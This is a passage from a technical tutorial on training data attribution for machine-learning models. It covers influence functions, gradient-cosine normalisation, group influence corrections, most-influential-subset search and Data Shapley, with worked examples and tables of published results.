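A representer value can be large because the training and test feature vectors point in similar directions, because the training feature vector has a large norm, or because the residual is large. Only the first reflects how well the training example matches the test example.

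Suppose the test example has features $(1, 0)$. Training example A has features $(1, 0)$, the same as the test example, and B has features $(6, 6)$. The inner product is 1 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks first if their residuals are equal. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(f, f_{\text{test}}) = \frac{f^\top f_{\text{test}}}{\|f\|\,\|f_{\text{test}}\|}$$

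The cosine is 1 for A and $6/\sqrt{72} \approx 0.71$ for B, so A ranks first.

The residual can widen the gap. Suppose A and B have the same label, and the network gives that label a probability of 0.99 for A and 0.4 for B. The residuals for that class then have sizes 0.01 and 0.6. Apart from a shared factor, A's representer value is 0.01 and B's is 3.6, which is 360 times as large.

Full gradients have the same problem. As Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, show for logistic regression, the product of two examples' gradients splits into two parts:

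$$\nabla L(z)^\top \nabla L(z') = \left(r^\top r'\right)\left(f^\top f'\right)$$

In a deep network, the chain rule makes each example's gradient the product of its residual and the derivative of the network's outputs, so a small residual tends to shrink the whole gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for a network with one output and a common loss such as logistic loss, if one example has a lower loss than another, it also has a smaller residual. The penalty affects influence functions, TracIn and representer points, so examples that the network fits badly can dominate the scores from all three.

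### The same examples at the top of many lists

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often influence functions return the same examples. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 entries but only 4,869 different images. The network gave these images' labels an average probability of only 0.51. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the average for the most helpful image for each test image was 0.17, so the model misclassified most of these images.

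In a clearer example, a network that guesses the language of a surname correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six training names with the highest influence were all Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Jugai" and "Bakai". These names might well have a large effect on the model, but they are a poor explanation of why it got "Vasyukov" right.

Barshan and colleagues therefore looked for the training example that could change the loss on the test example the most if the change to the model as a whole had to stay small. Write $g = \nabla L(z)$ for the training gradient. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g$. If the parameters may move by at most $\delta$, then $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta/\|H^{-1}g\|$ in size. Multiplying the influence score by this limit and dropping $\delta$, which is the same for every example,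 gives

$$\text{RelatIF}_\theta(z) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g}{\|H^{-1}g\|}$$

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters:

$$\text{RelatIF}_\ell(z) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}}$$

For a fixed test example, the first version ranks training examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the movement of the parameters. The second version also ranks by a cosine, but with lengths and angles measured using the inverse curvature. The number under the square root in the second version is the training example's influence on its own loss.

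With this second version, the lists for CIFAR-10 contained 26,550 different images, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.92. For "Vasyukov", the first version returned six Russian names, all ending in "kov".

For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit model without the top-ranked training image. The table gives the average effects. The last column combines the changes in loss over the whole training set.

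| Ranking | Rise in test loss | Movement of parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest image in pixels | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The images RelatIF selected had nearly as much effect on the test image as those selected by influence functions, and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The standard errors in the first column are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the difference between the two methods in that column may be due to chance. The model was a logistic regression, for which influence scores are most accurate.

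### Replacing gradients with unit vectors

RelatIF needs an extra inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example. Dividing each gradient by its length is simpler, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that the two methods are closely related. If damping is much larger than the curvature, $H^{-1}g$ is close to $g$ divided by the damping value, so the first version of RelatIF ranks training examples in nearly the same order as the cosine between gradients.

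Hammoudeh and Lowd divide by the length in several existing methods. Applied to TracIn with saved checkpoints, this gives the score they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), which is, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \cos\left(\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}),\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})\right)$$

Dividing by the test gradient's length also matters, because otherwise the few checkpoints where that gradient is large would dominate the sum. The modified representer-point score keeps only the sign of the weight $\alpha_i$. This removes the effect of the residual's size but not of the features' length, so B would still rank above A in the example above.

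Researchers who wanted to find training examples planted by an attacker began with a case that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photos, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. These networks always classified test zeros as aeroplanes, compared with about half of the time for networks trained without the zeros. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked them in the top five for a test zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

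The zeros were so easy to learn that their losses were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photos. After normalisation, all the methods consistently put zeros in the top five. Normalisation also improved a measure of how well the whole ranking separated zeros from photos by a factor of up to 25, and GAS did best.

The near-zero scores for single zeros may still have been right, because removing one zero would probably have changed very little with 149 others in the data. Normalising helped because the task was to find the whole group of zeros.

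Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested data with nothing planted. They picked test images that a two-class network misclassified in 10% to 20% of runs, removed the top-ranked training images, and trained 20 new networks on the rest. On average over 30 trials for each of five pairs of classes, removing images by the normalised rankings raised the misclassification rate at least as much as removing them by the original rankings, whatever share of the data was removed.

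A few layers can also dominate the gradient of a single example. In one of the networks, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half the length of an attacked image's gradient. Dividing each layer's gradient by its own length prevents these two layers from dominating, and this version did best in most of the removal tests on ordinary data.

### Does cosine give better explanations?

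Hanawa and colleagues compared scores on six datasets of images, text and tables. In one test, they checked whether the top-ranked training example had the class that the model predicted for the test example. In another, they merged the classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example. The table gives the average success rates.

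| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features, inner product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last-layer features, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Gradients, inner product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |

Cosine did better than the inner product in every pair. Hanawa and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images selected by the inner products and influence functions were the few with extremely long gradients. These methods often selected the same images for test images of different classes.

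For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the curvature estimate evidently mattered at least as much as normalising for length. Influence functions passed the same-class test 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes, and RelatIF passed only 12% of the time. Replacing the Hessian in RelatIF with the Fisher matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative, raised the pass rate to 93%.

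These tests also favour gradient cosine. In logistic regression, it equals the cosine between the residuals times the cosine between the features. The residual is negative or zero for an example's own class and positive or zero for every other class, so the cosine between the residuals of two examples of the same class is never negative. A score with this property tends to pass a test for matching classes. The residual cosine alone did no better than chance on the merged classes, so the rest of the gradient does add useful information.

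Hanawa and colleagues present the tests as minimum requirements for an explanation that users will find plausible. The tests don't measure the effects of retraining. The dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would have counted as failures under these tests.

### Long texts in language models

A text's gradient is often the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so long texts tend to have long gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that without normalisation, their searches often returned long passages that had nothing to do with the query. Their method, TrackStar, first computes

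$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and then takes the cosine between $G(z)$ and $G(z_{\text{test}})$. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that shrinks the gradient, and $R$ approximates the curvature.

$R$ also corrects for the queries' shared wording. All the queries about a type of fact use the same template, so their gradients have a lot in common, and many of the top passages merely resembled the template. Chang and colleagues estimate $R$ partly from the queries' gradients, which reduces the weight of what those gradients share.

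They applied the method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data, using 5,415 facts as queries. The table's first results column gives the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. The second gives the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a single passage, averaged over the top ten passages.

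| Method | Finding the fact | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gradients, inner product | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Both gradient rows include the division by $\sqrt{V}$ but not $R$. Normalising the gradients made by far the biggest difference. Keyword search was still much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on those passages raised the model's probability of the fact less than training on the passages found with normalised gradients.

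The last column is surprising because normalisation penalises passages with a large effect on the model overall, which might be expected to affect the query strongly too. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise from the scores. But in Barshan and colleagues' digit model, the unnormalised scores found images with at least as large an effect as the normalised ones did. Perhaps normalising improves influence estimates only where the raw ones are poor. One extra training step is also a weaker test than retraining.

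Normalisation didn't remove every irrelevant passage. When the model wrongly identified the word "Présent" as English, one of the top passages for this answer was a website notice that repeated "English and All Languages" over and over.

*CompassPlay* (2026) includes a small test of cosine in a different role. It trains a model while rewarding the choice of practice material whose gradient matches a reference gradient, with the match measured by either cosine or inner product. In a comparison of two runs, the inner product gave better results on unfamiliar tests early in training, but cosine was ahead by 2 to 3 percentage points in the last quarter. Both runs used the same random seed, so these differences could be due to chance.

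### What remains after dividing by length

An example can rank high for almost every output even if its gradient isn't long. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied this in four music-generating models fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips. They put each output's scores on a common scale, averaged each clip's scores over 480 outputs, and calculated how much of the total variation these averages accounted for. In the smallest model, the averages accounted for 10.6% with either inner products or cosine, and in another model for 40.3% with inner products and 40.1% with cosine. Random scores would have given about 0.2%.

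A clip's average score depended on how closely its gradient matched a direction that the outputs' gradients had in common, and had almost no correlation with the gradient's length. The clips all had the same duration, so their gradients may have varied less in length than those of web texts. Methods that include curvature reduced the shared part. In the model where cosine similarity left 40%, LoGRA left about 13% and TRAK about 4%.

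Han and colleagues subtracted each clip's average score to isolate its effect on a particular output. They also retrained the models without the 3,000 clips with the highest averages. In all four models, this lowered the probability of the outputs as a whole more than removing random clips did. The average score thus reflects a real effect, even though it doesn't help explain why one output differs from another.

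In language models, the direction of a gradient may depend more on the form of an answer than on its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice, and structured data. They then compared the gradients in eight models by cosine similarity, corrected for noise within each dataset. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different formats.

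Kim and colleagues also examined the fine-tuning examples that LESS selects by gradient cosine. When the target was a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the data as a whole. They note that training on the right format often improves benchmark scores. The result is more of a problem for anyone who reads a high cosine as evidence that two examples require the same knowledge or skill.

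### When size is worth keeping

Normalised scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example, which someone deciding what data to delete needs to know. In the earlier example with eight 0s and two 10s, the influence function predicts that removing a 10 raises the test loss by 6.4 and that removing a 0 lowers it by 1.6. The model has only one parameter, so every cosine is 1 or −1. The normalised scores of a 10 and a 0 therefore differ only in sign, although removing the 10 has about four times the effect.

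Gradient size also reveals label errors. The search for mislabelled emails ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. A cosine score would rank all the emails equally, because the cosine between an example's gradient and itself is always 1. RelatIF divides by the square root of an example's influence on its own loss, the same quantity the search used for ranking. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone fitting a model to data with faulty examples may want to see both the influence and RelatIF rankings.

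Magnitude usually gets in the way of explaining a single prediction, because the examples with the largest effects on the model appear in the explanations of many unrelated predictions. It is less clear whether to remove magnitude when the scores are used to pay musicians for their part in generated music. Han and colleagues point out that with raw scores, part of every payment would go to the same few recordings, whatever the model had generated. But the model does depend on those recordings, so removing the shared part means deciding to pay musicians only for their effect on particular outputs.

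To check how much a ranking depends on gradient length, one can rank the examples by length alone, without using the target. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) includes this control in its tests of scores for reinforcement learning. If gradient length identifies the right examples about as well as the full score does, the score's success reveals little about the behaviour it was supposed to explain. In a search for label errors, the same result would mean that ranking by length, which takes less computation, is good enough.

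## Scoring a set of points

People often need to know the effect of a whole set of training examples. For instance, a company may have to delete everything one person supplied, or may want to know whether a batch of labels did more harm than good. The usual method is to add up the individual examples' scores. Ranking sets by this sum often works well, but the sum can be far from the actual size of the effect, and the examples with the highest individual scores don't always form the most influential set.

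### Why the scores add up

Write $K$ for the curvature of the total training loss, including any penalty on the parameters. This is $n$ times the Hessian of the average loss used so far. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$. If every member of a set $S$ loses the same small amount of weight, the gradient of the lost part is the sum of the members' gradients. The same inverse curvature multiplies all of them, so the influence function predicts that removing the set moves the parameters by

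$$\Delta\theta \approx K^{-1}g_S = \sum_{i\in S}K^{-1}g_i, \qquad g_S=\sum_{i\in S}g_i$$

Multiplying by the target's gradient gives the set a score equal to the sum of its members' individual scores, so one calculation per training example is enough to score any set.

The prediction is additive because it uses only the first derivative. The true effect of retraining without a set generally isn't additive, because removing the set also removes its contribution to the curvature, and $K$ doesn't account for that change.

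### Two identical points

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two identical training points, each with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. A penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ pulls the parameter towards zero. The total curvature is $1+1+0.1=2.1$, and the best fit is $2/2.1\approx 0.952$. At that fit, the gradient of each point's loss is $0.952-1=-0.048$, so the influence function predicts that removing one point changes $\theta$ by $-0.048/2.1=-0.023$.

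| Points removed | New fit | True change | Summed influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.909 | −0.043 | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| Both | 0 | −0.952 | −0.045 | −0.952 |

The Newton step in the last column divides by the curvature that remains after the removal:

$$\Delta\theta \approx (K-K_S)^{-1}g_S$$

$K_S$ is the total curvature of the removed points. Removing both points leaves only the penalty's curvature of 0.1, so the step is $-0.095/0.1\approx-0.952$. The step is exact here because the losses are quadratic.

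More accurate individual scores would not fix the sum. The true leave-one-out effects are −0.043 each, which add up to −0.087, less than a tenth of the true effect of removing both. Removing either point alone has little effect because the model can learn the same thing from the other. A low leave-one-out effect therefore means only that the model can do without the example as long as the rest of the data stay.

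The true change is 21 times the summed influence because the curvature falls from 2.1 to 0.1. With 100 copies of the point, removing ten would lower the curvature only from 100.1 to 90.1, and the sum would be about 10% too small. Duplicates therefore make the sum far too small only when most of them are removed.

When someone adds data, the error is in the opposite direction, and the influence function overestimates the change. With no data, $\theta$ is 0 and the curvature is 0.1, so the influence function predicts that adding one of these points will raise $\theta$ by 10, and that adding both will raise it by 20. The first point actually raises $\theta$ by 0.909, and the second raises it by a further 0.043.

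### Large groups in convex models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurate the sums are on real data. They used logistic regression, except on handwritten digits, where they used its many-class version, softmax regression. The five datasets had between 1,800 and 55,000 training points and included the hospital records, spam emails, and dog and fish photos that Koh and Liang had used.

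For each dataset, the experiments used about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and retrained the model without each group. Most groups were meant to be hard cases, with members that shared a feature value, had similar features or gradients, belonged to one class, or all had a large influence on the same test point.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and target. The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, except for groups whose removal should lower the loss on a test point. The test loss curves upwards, so a large change in the parameters lowers it less than its slope suggests, which counteracts the usual underestimate.

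Koh and colleagues also found that the Newton step was very accurate on most of these datasets, so the errors came mainly from using the old curvature. To see when this matters, they analysed the removal of $m$ copies of a single point. For the model's prediction on a test point, the Newton step then equals the summed influence multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-mh}$$

Here $h$ is the point's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in the point's own direction that comes from one copy. In the example above, $h=1/2.1\approx 0.476$ and $m=2$, so the factor is 21. The factor is never below 1, so the sum underestimates the Newton step. It is at most $1+\sigma/\lambda$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss on the data and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the penalty. The two identical points reach this limit, since $1+2/0.1=21$.

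Koh and colleagues proved a similar pair of limits for any group when the target is the loss on the removed points themselves, up to error terms that shrink as the penalty grows. For predictions on other test points, they showed with two artificial datasets that no such limits exist in general:

- They drew 120 points in 60 dimensions and looked for pairs whose removal moves the parameters in a different direction from the one the influence function predicts. They then chose a test point for which the summed influence and the Newton step were almost unrelated across these pairs, and sometimes had opposite signs.
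- They placed copies of four points along two axes, so that the factor $1/(1-mh)$ grew quickly along one axis and slowly along the other. A group with a small summed influence could then have a larger effect than a group with a large one.

The theory doesn't explain why the sums did so well on real data. The penalties in the experiments were so weak that the proven limits allowed much larger errors than those observed. Koh and colleagues leave this question open.

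They also scored groups that already existed in the data. The examples in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, were written by 380 crowdworkers. The summed influence of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of between 0.77 and 0.86 with the effect of retraining without them. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, and the scores correctly predicted that the model would do better without them.

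All these models have convex losses, so any minimum of the loss is the best possible fit, and retraining finds it. In a deep network, a summed score also includes the errors in the individual points' scores. The high correlations for logistic regression are therefore weak evidence that summing scores works for deep networks.

### Adding an interaction term

The Newton step needs a new inverse for every set. A cheaper option is to expand it as a series and keep the first two terms:

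$$(K-K_S)^{-1}g_S = K^{-1}g_S + K^{-1}K_SK^{-1}g_S + \dots$$

The first term is the summed influence. $K_S$ and $g_S$ are both sums over the set, so the second term contains a contribution from every pair of members, which combines the curvature of one with the gradient of the other. These contributions make up the interaction term.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, use a version in which the remaining examples gain weight as the set loses it, so that the total weight stays the same. If $p$ is the fraction of the data removed, this gives

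$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\left[(1-2p)\,K^{-1}g_S + K^{-1}K_SK^{-1}g_S\right]$$

For a large random set, $K_S$ is close to $pK$, and the formula reduces to the summed influence divided by $1-p$. The interaction term matters most when the set's curvature differs from that of the full dataset, as it does when all the set's points belong to one class. Once $K^{-1}g_S$ has been computed, the term requires only one more Hessian-vector product.

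Basu and colleagues compared the two kinds of score with the results of retraining, using logistic regression on MNIST and a test digit that the model got wrong. They removed sets containing between 1.6% and 60% of the training data. When they removed half of the data at random, the interaction term improved the correlation by more than 55%, but it made little difference for small random sets. For sets drawn from a single class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size.

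The first two terms of the series are not enough when a set supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction. For the two identical points, each term is 0.952 times the previous one, so the first two sum to only −0.089, while the true value is −0.952.

The interaction term also improved the estimates only marginally for a neural network with two hidden layers. Both the first-order and second-order estimates understated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining.

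Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the calculation. They keep the ordinary estimate of how the parameters move, $u_i=K^{-1}g_i$ for each member, but take account of the target's own curvature, $H_f$. When the target $f$ is a loss, the predicted rise after removing the set is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

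A pair's interaction is positive when removing either member would change the model in a similar way. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that this happens when two examples have similar features and the same label, so losing both is worse than the sum of their separate scores suggests. If the features are similar but the labels differ, the interaction is negative. Such pairs are more useful together than their separate scores suggest, because they help locate the boundary between the classes.

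Heo and colleagues tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. They chose sets of similar examples and retrained from scratch without each set. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation in every case and beat the plain sum by up to 0.67. The interaction term from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and combining the two corrections either changed little or made the estimate much worse.

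The good results may depend on using the average loss on held-out data as the target. A trained model is usually near a low point of that loss, where the slope is small and the curvature matters more. The method can't correct a poor estimate of how far the parameters move. For example, if the target for the two identical points is the loss on a third copy, removing both raises that loss by 0.499. The plain sum predicts an increase of 0.0022, and adding the interaction term raises the prediction only to 0.0032.

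### Searching for the most influential set

Sometimes the set is not given, and the task is to find the $k$ examples whose removal would change a prediction the most. Economists have used such searches to test whether a study's conclusion depends on a few observations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the obvious method, scoring every example once and taking the top $k$, can fail even in linear regression.

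It can fail even for $k=1$. The true effect of removing one point is its influence estimate divided by $1-h$, so the estimate is too small for every point, and most of all for outliers with high leverage. Correcting each score for leverage is easy in linear regression, but this doesn't fix the problem with duplicates. Removing $m$ copies of a point has

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

times the effect of removing one. In the example with two identical points this ratio is 22, whereas adding their effects assumes that it is 2. A cluster of similar points can therefore be the most influential set even if none of its members would rank near the top.

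The effects of two points can also cancel. Suppose we fit a straight line to the four points below. Its prediction at $x=1$ is −1.5, and we want to raise that prediction. The table gives the exact change in the prediction when we remove each point, first from the full data and then after removing B.

| Point | $x$ | $y$ | Change, full data | Change, after removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | +1.50 | −0.17 |
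| B | 0 | −7 | +1.67 | |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −4.50 | +0.83 |

Ranking the points once would select A and B, but removing both raises the prediction by only 1.5, less than removing B alone. B pulls the line down so far that it passes below A. A then pulls the left end up, which tilts the right end down. Without B, the line passes above A, so A pulls the left end down, which tilts the right end up. Removing B and D raises the prediction by 2.5, the most of any pair, even though removing D alone would lower it more than removing any other single point.

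An adaptive greedy search removes the top point, retrains, scores the remaining points again, and repeats. Here it would find B and then D. Hu and colleagues proved that it finds the best pair in a class of cancellation problems, provided the single most influential point belongs to that pair. They compared it with ranking the points once and taking the top ones, using linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on a table of waveforms, and a two-layer network on MNIST. The adaptive search found sets with a larger average effect at every set size in all three cases.

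The adaptive search still misses clusters because it can't undo a choice. Suppose two identical points have individual effects of 0.043, but removing both has an effect of 0.952. The search would first remove an unrelated point with an effect of 0.1. It also has to train a new model for every point it removes. For the neural network, Hu and colleagues averaged over five networks to reduce noise, which multiplies the retraining by five, so they used approximations that needed less computation. A fast method that always works is unlikely to exist, since finding the best set is very hard even for linear regression.

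The interaction term from Basu and colleagues makes it possible to choose the whole set at once, without retraining, by solving an optimisation problem. On artificial data, this method found sets with higher scores than ranking the points once did. But Basu and colleagues calculated those scores with the same formula they used to choose the sets, so the test doesn't show that removing these sets would have a larger effect.

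These failures also raise doubt about the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares summed scores with the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high LDS means that a method is accurate or only that it fits the additivity assumption.

### Choosing data to add

The same problem arises in choosing training data, because the examples with the highest scores tend to resemble one another. Heo and colleagues choose examples one at a time, without retraining between choices, and use their interaction term to lower the score of any candidate that resembles the ones already chosen. In a small test on MNIST, ranking by influence alone selected examples from only a few digit classes when the selection was small, and networks trained on its selections did worse than networks trained on random selections. With the interaction term, the selection was about as varied as a random one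 and gave a lower test loss.

For each of seven tasks, they then chose 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives test scores for school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and reading comprehension (SQuAD), averaged over five runs.

| How the examples were chosen | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of all seven |
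|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS (gradient cosine) | 41.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Similar internal representations | 58.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Influence with interaction term | 52.7 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

Ranking by individual influence did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. The method with the interaction term uses the same influence calculation, so the difference in their results shows how much redundancy matters here. On GSM8K, choosing examples with similar representations worked even better, perhaps because the problems are so alike that training on near-copies of them helps most.

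### What a single sum hides

A summed score near zero can mean that no member of a set matters much, or that some members strongly help the target while others strongly hurt it. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe this geometrically in *Groups Don't Move as One*. For a set of $m$ examples, they multiply each member's predicted movement of the parameters by $m$, which shows where the parameters would go if every member had that member's gradient. The usual estimate for the set is the average of these $m$ points.

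Choi and colleagues measure how spread out the points are, which the centroid doesn't show. For a particular target, their measure is half the variance of the members' scores. Among random sets containing 1% of the data, those with more spread tended to have larger errors. The median rank correlation between spread and squared error was 0.87 for logistic regression on the dog and fish photos, 0.70 for a network on MNIST and 0.53 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. With half of the data removed, all three correlations fell below 0.15, so spread is a poor predictor of error for large sets.

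The new method improves the estimate by splitting the set into clusters of examples with similar gradients and giving each cluster's predicted movement its own weight. The ordinary sum gives every cluster a weight of 1. The new method chooses the weights by solving a small problem that includes the curvature of the removed examples. This is in effect a Newton step restricted to combinations of the clusters' movements. With one cluster, it can only lengthen or shorten the original estimate, which would be enough to get the two identical points exactly right.

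The table gives the median $R^2$ over the test examples, measured on 100 random sets per model. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predicted changes match the reference values exactly, in size as well as order.

| Model and share of data removed | Sum | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Network, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
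| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

For both neural networks, most of the improvement came from rescaling the whole estimate. The sums already ranked the sets almost perfectly, with median rank correlations of at least 0.98 for all three models, so the correction is mainly useful for estimating the size of an effect.

These figures are much higher than those from most comparisons with retraining because the reference values come from the proximal Bregman response function, the modified training problem that keeps the network near its current parameters and outputs. They show that the correction comes closer to the solution of that problem, but not that it predicts the result of retraining. The sets were also random, so the test provides little evidence about sets made up of duplicates or one person's data.

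The clusters could be very uneven in size. In one set of 6,000 MNIST digits, one cluster had 5,997 members and the other had three. Yet leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median $R^2$ across the 100 MNIST sets from 0.995 to 0.636. A few examples with unusually large gradients may therefore account for much of a large set's effect.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, avoid a plain sum by learning from the results of real training runs. Their method, AirRep, turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how well each training text matches the test text. The score for a set is a weighted average of these matches:

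$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{|s_j|}}$$

The strongest matches, positive or negative, get the most weight, because Sun and colleagues found that a test example usually depends on only a few training examples. They trained the system on the results of fine-tuning a small language model on 10,000 different subsets. Its LDS averaged 0.26 across four collections of fine-tuning data, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. The two methods differ in how they represent texts and how they combine scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weighted average contributed.

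In AirRep, a set of copies of one text gets the same score as a single copy, so duplicates aren't counted twice. But each text's weight depends only on how well it matches the test text relative to the other texts in the set. Two copies of one text therefore get the same score as two different texts that match equally well, even though the model may learn more from the different texts.

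## Scores from training on many subsets

The leave-one-out effect is near zero for an example that has a copy elsewhere in the data. Another approach measures what the example adds to many different subsets, including some without the copy, and averages the results.

### The Data Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory and divides a team's winnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat training examples as the team and the trained model's performance as the winnings. If $V(S)$ is the performance after training on the subset $S$, the value of example $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples is

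$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The same number comes from adding the examples one at a time in a random order, recording how much performance rises when $i$ is added, and averaging this rise over all possible orders.

Suppose A and A′ are identical training examples and B is a different one. The model answers 6 test questions correctly after training only on one or both copies of A, 3 after training only on B, 12 after training on B and at least one copy of A, and none without training. The table shows how many correct answers each example adds, for each order of adding the three to the training set.

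| Order | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, B, A′ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, A, A′ | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Shapley values add up to 12, the performance with all the data, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 6. But a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of removing data. Removing A alone changes nothing, despite its value of 3.5, and removing both copies reduces the number of correct answers by 9, although their values add up to 7.

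Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions. An example that never changes performance gets zero, two examples that always add the same amount get the same value, and if performance is a sum of separate scores, each example's value is the sum of its values for those scores. Leave-one-out also satisfies all three, although they state that it doesn't. It is ruled out by a fourth condition, that the values add up to the total performance, which *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) includes. That condition makes sense for dividing a payment, but someone looking for label errors may not need it.

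Computing the value exactly requires training on every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the examples instead. Adding an example late in an order hardly changes performance, so they stop once performance is close to its level with all the data and count the remaining gains as zero. One order of 1,000 patients may still take up to 1,000 training runs, and it gives only one sample of each patient's contribution.

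They planted wrong labels in three datasets and checked the examples in order, starting with the lowest value. This found the errors with fewer checks than leave-one-out, which for two of the three models was about as good as checking at random. They also valued whole sources of data, using records from 22 British health centres to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the best predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others, which may be why its data hurt the model.

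### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train networks on random subsets and then fit a simple formula that predicts a network's output from the list of examples it trained on. For one test image, the formula is

$$\hat f(S)=w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

Here $\hat f(S)$ is the predicted margin, the amount by which the correct class beats the best wrong one. The weight $w_i$ is the score of training example $i$. Given $m$ subsets $S_j$ and the measured margins $f(S_j)$, they choose the weights that minimise

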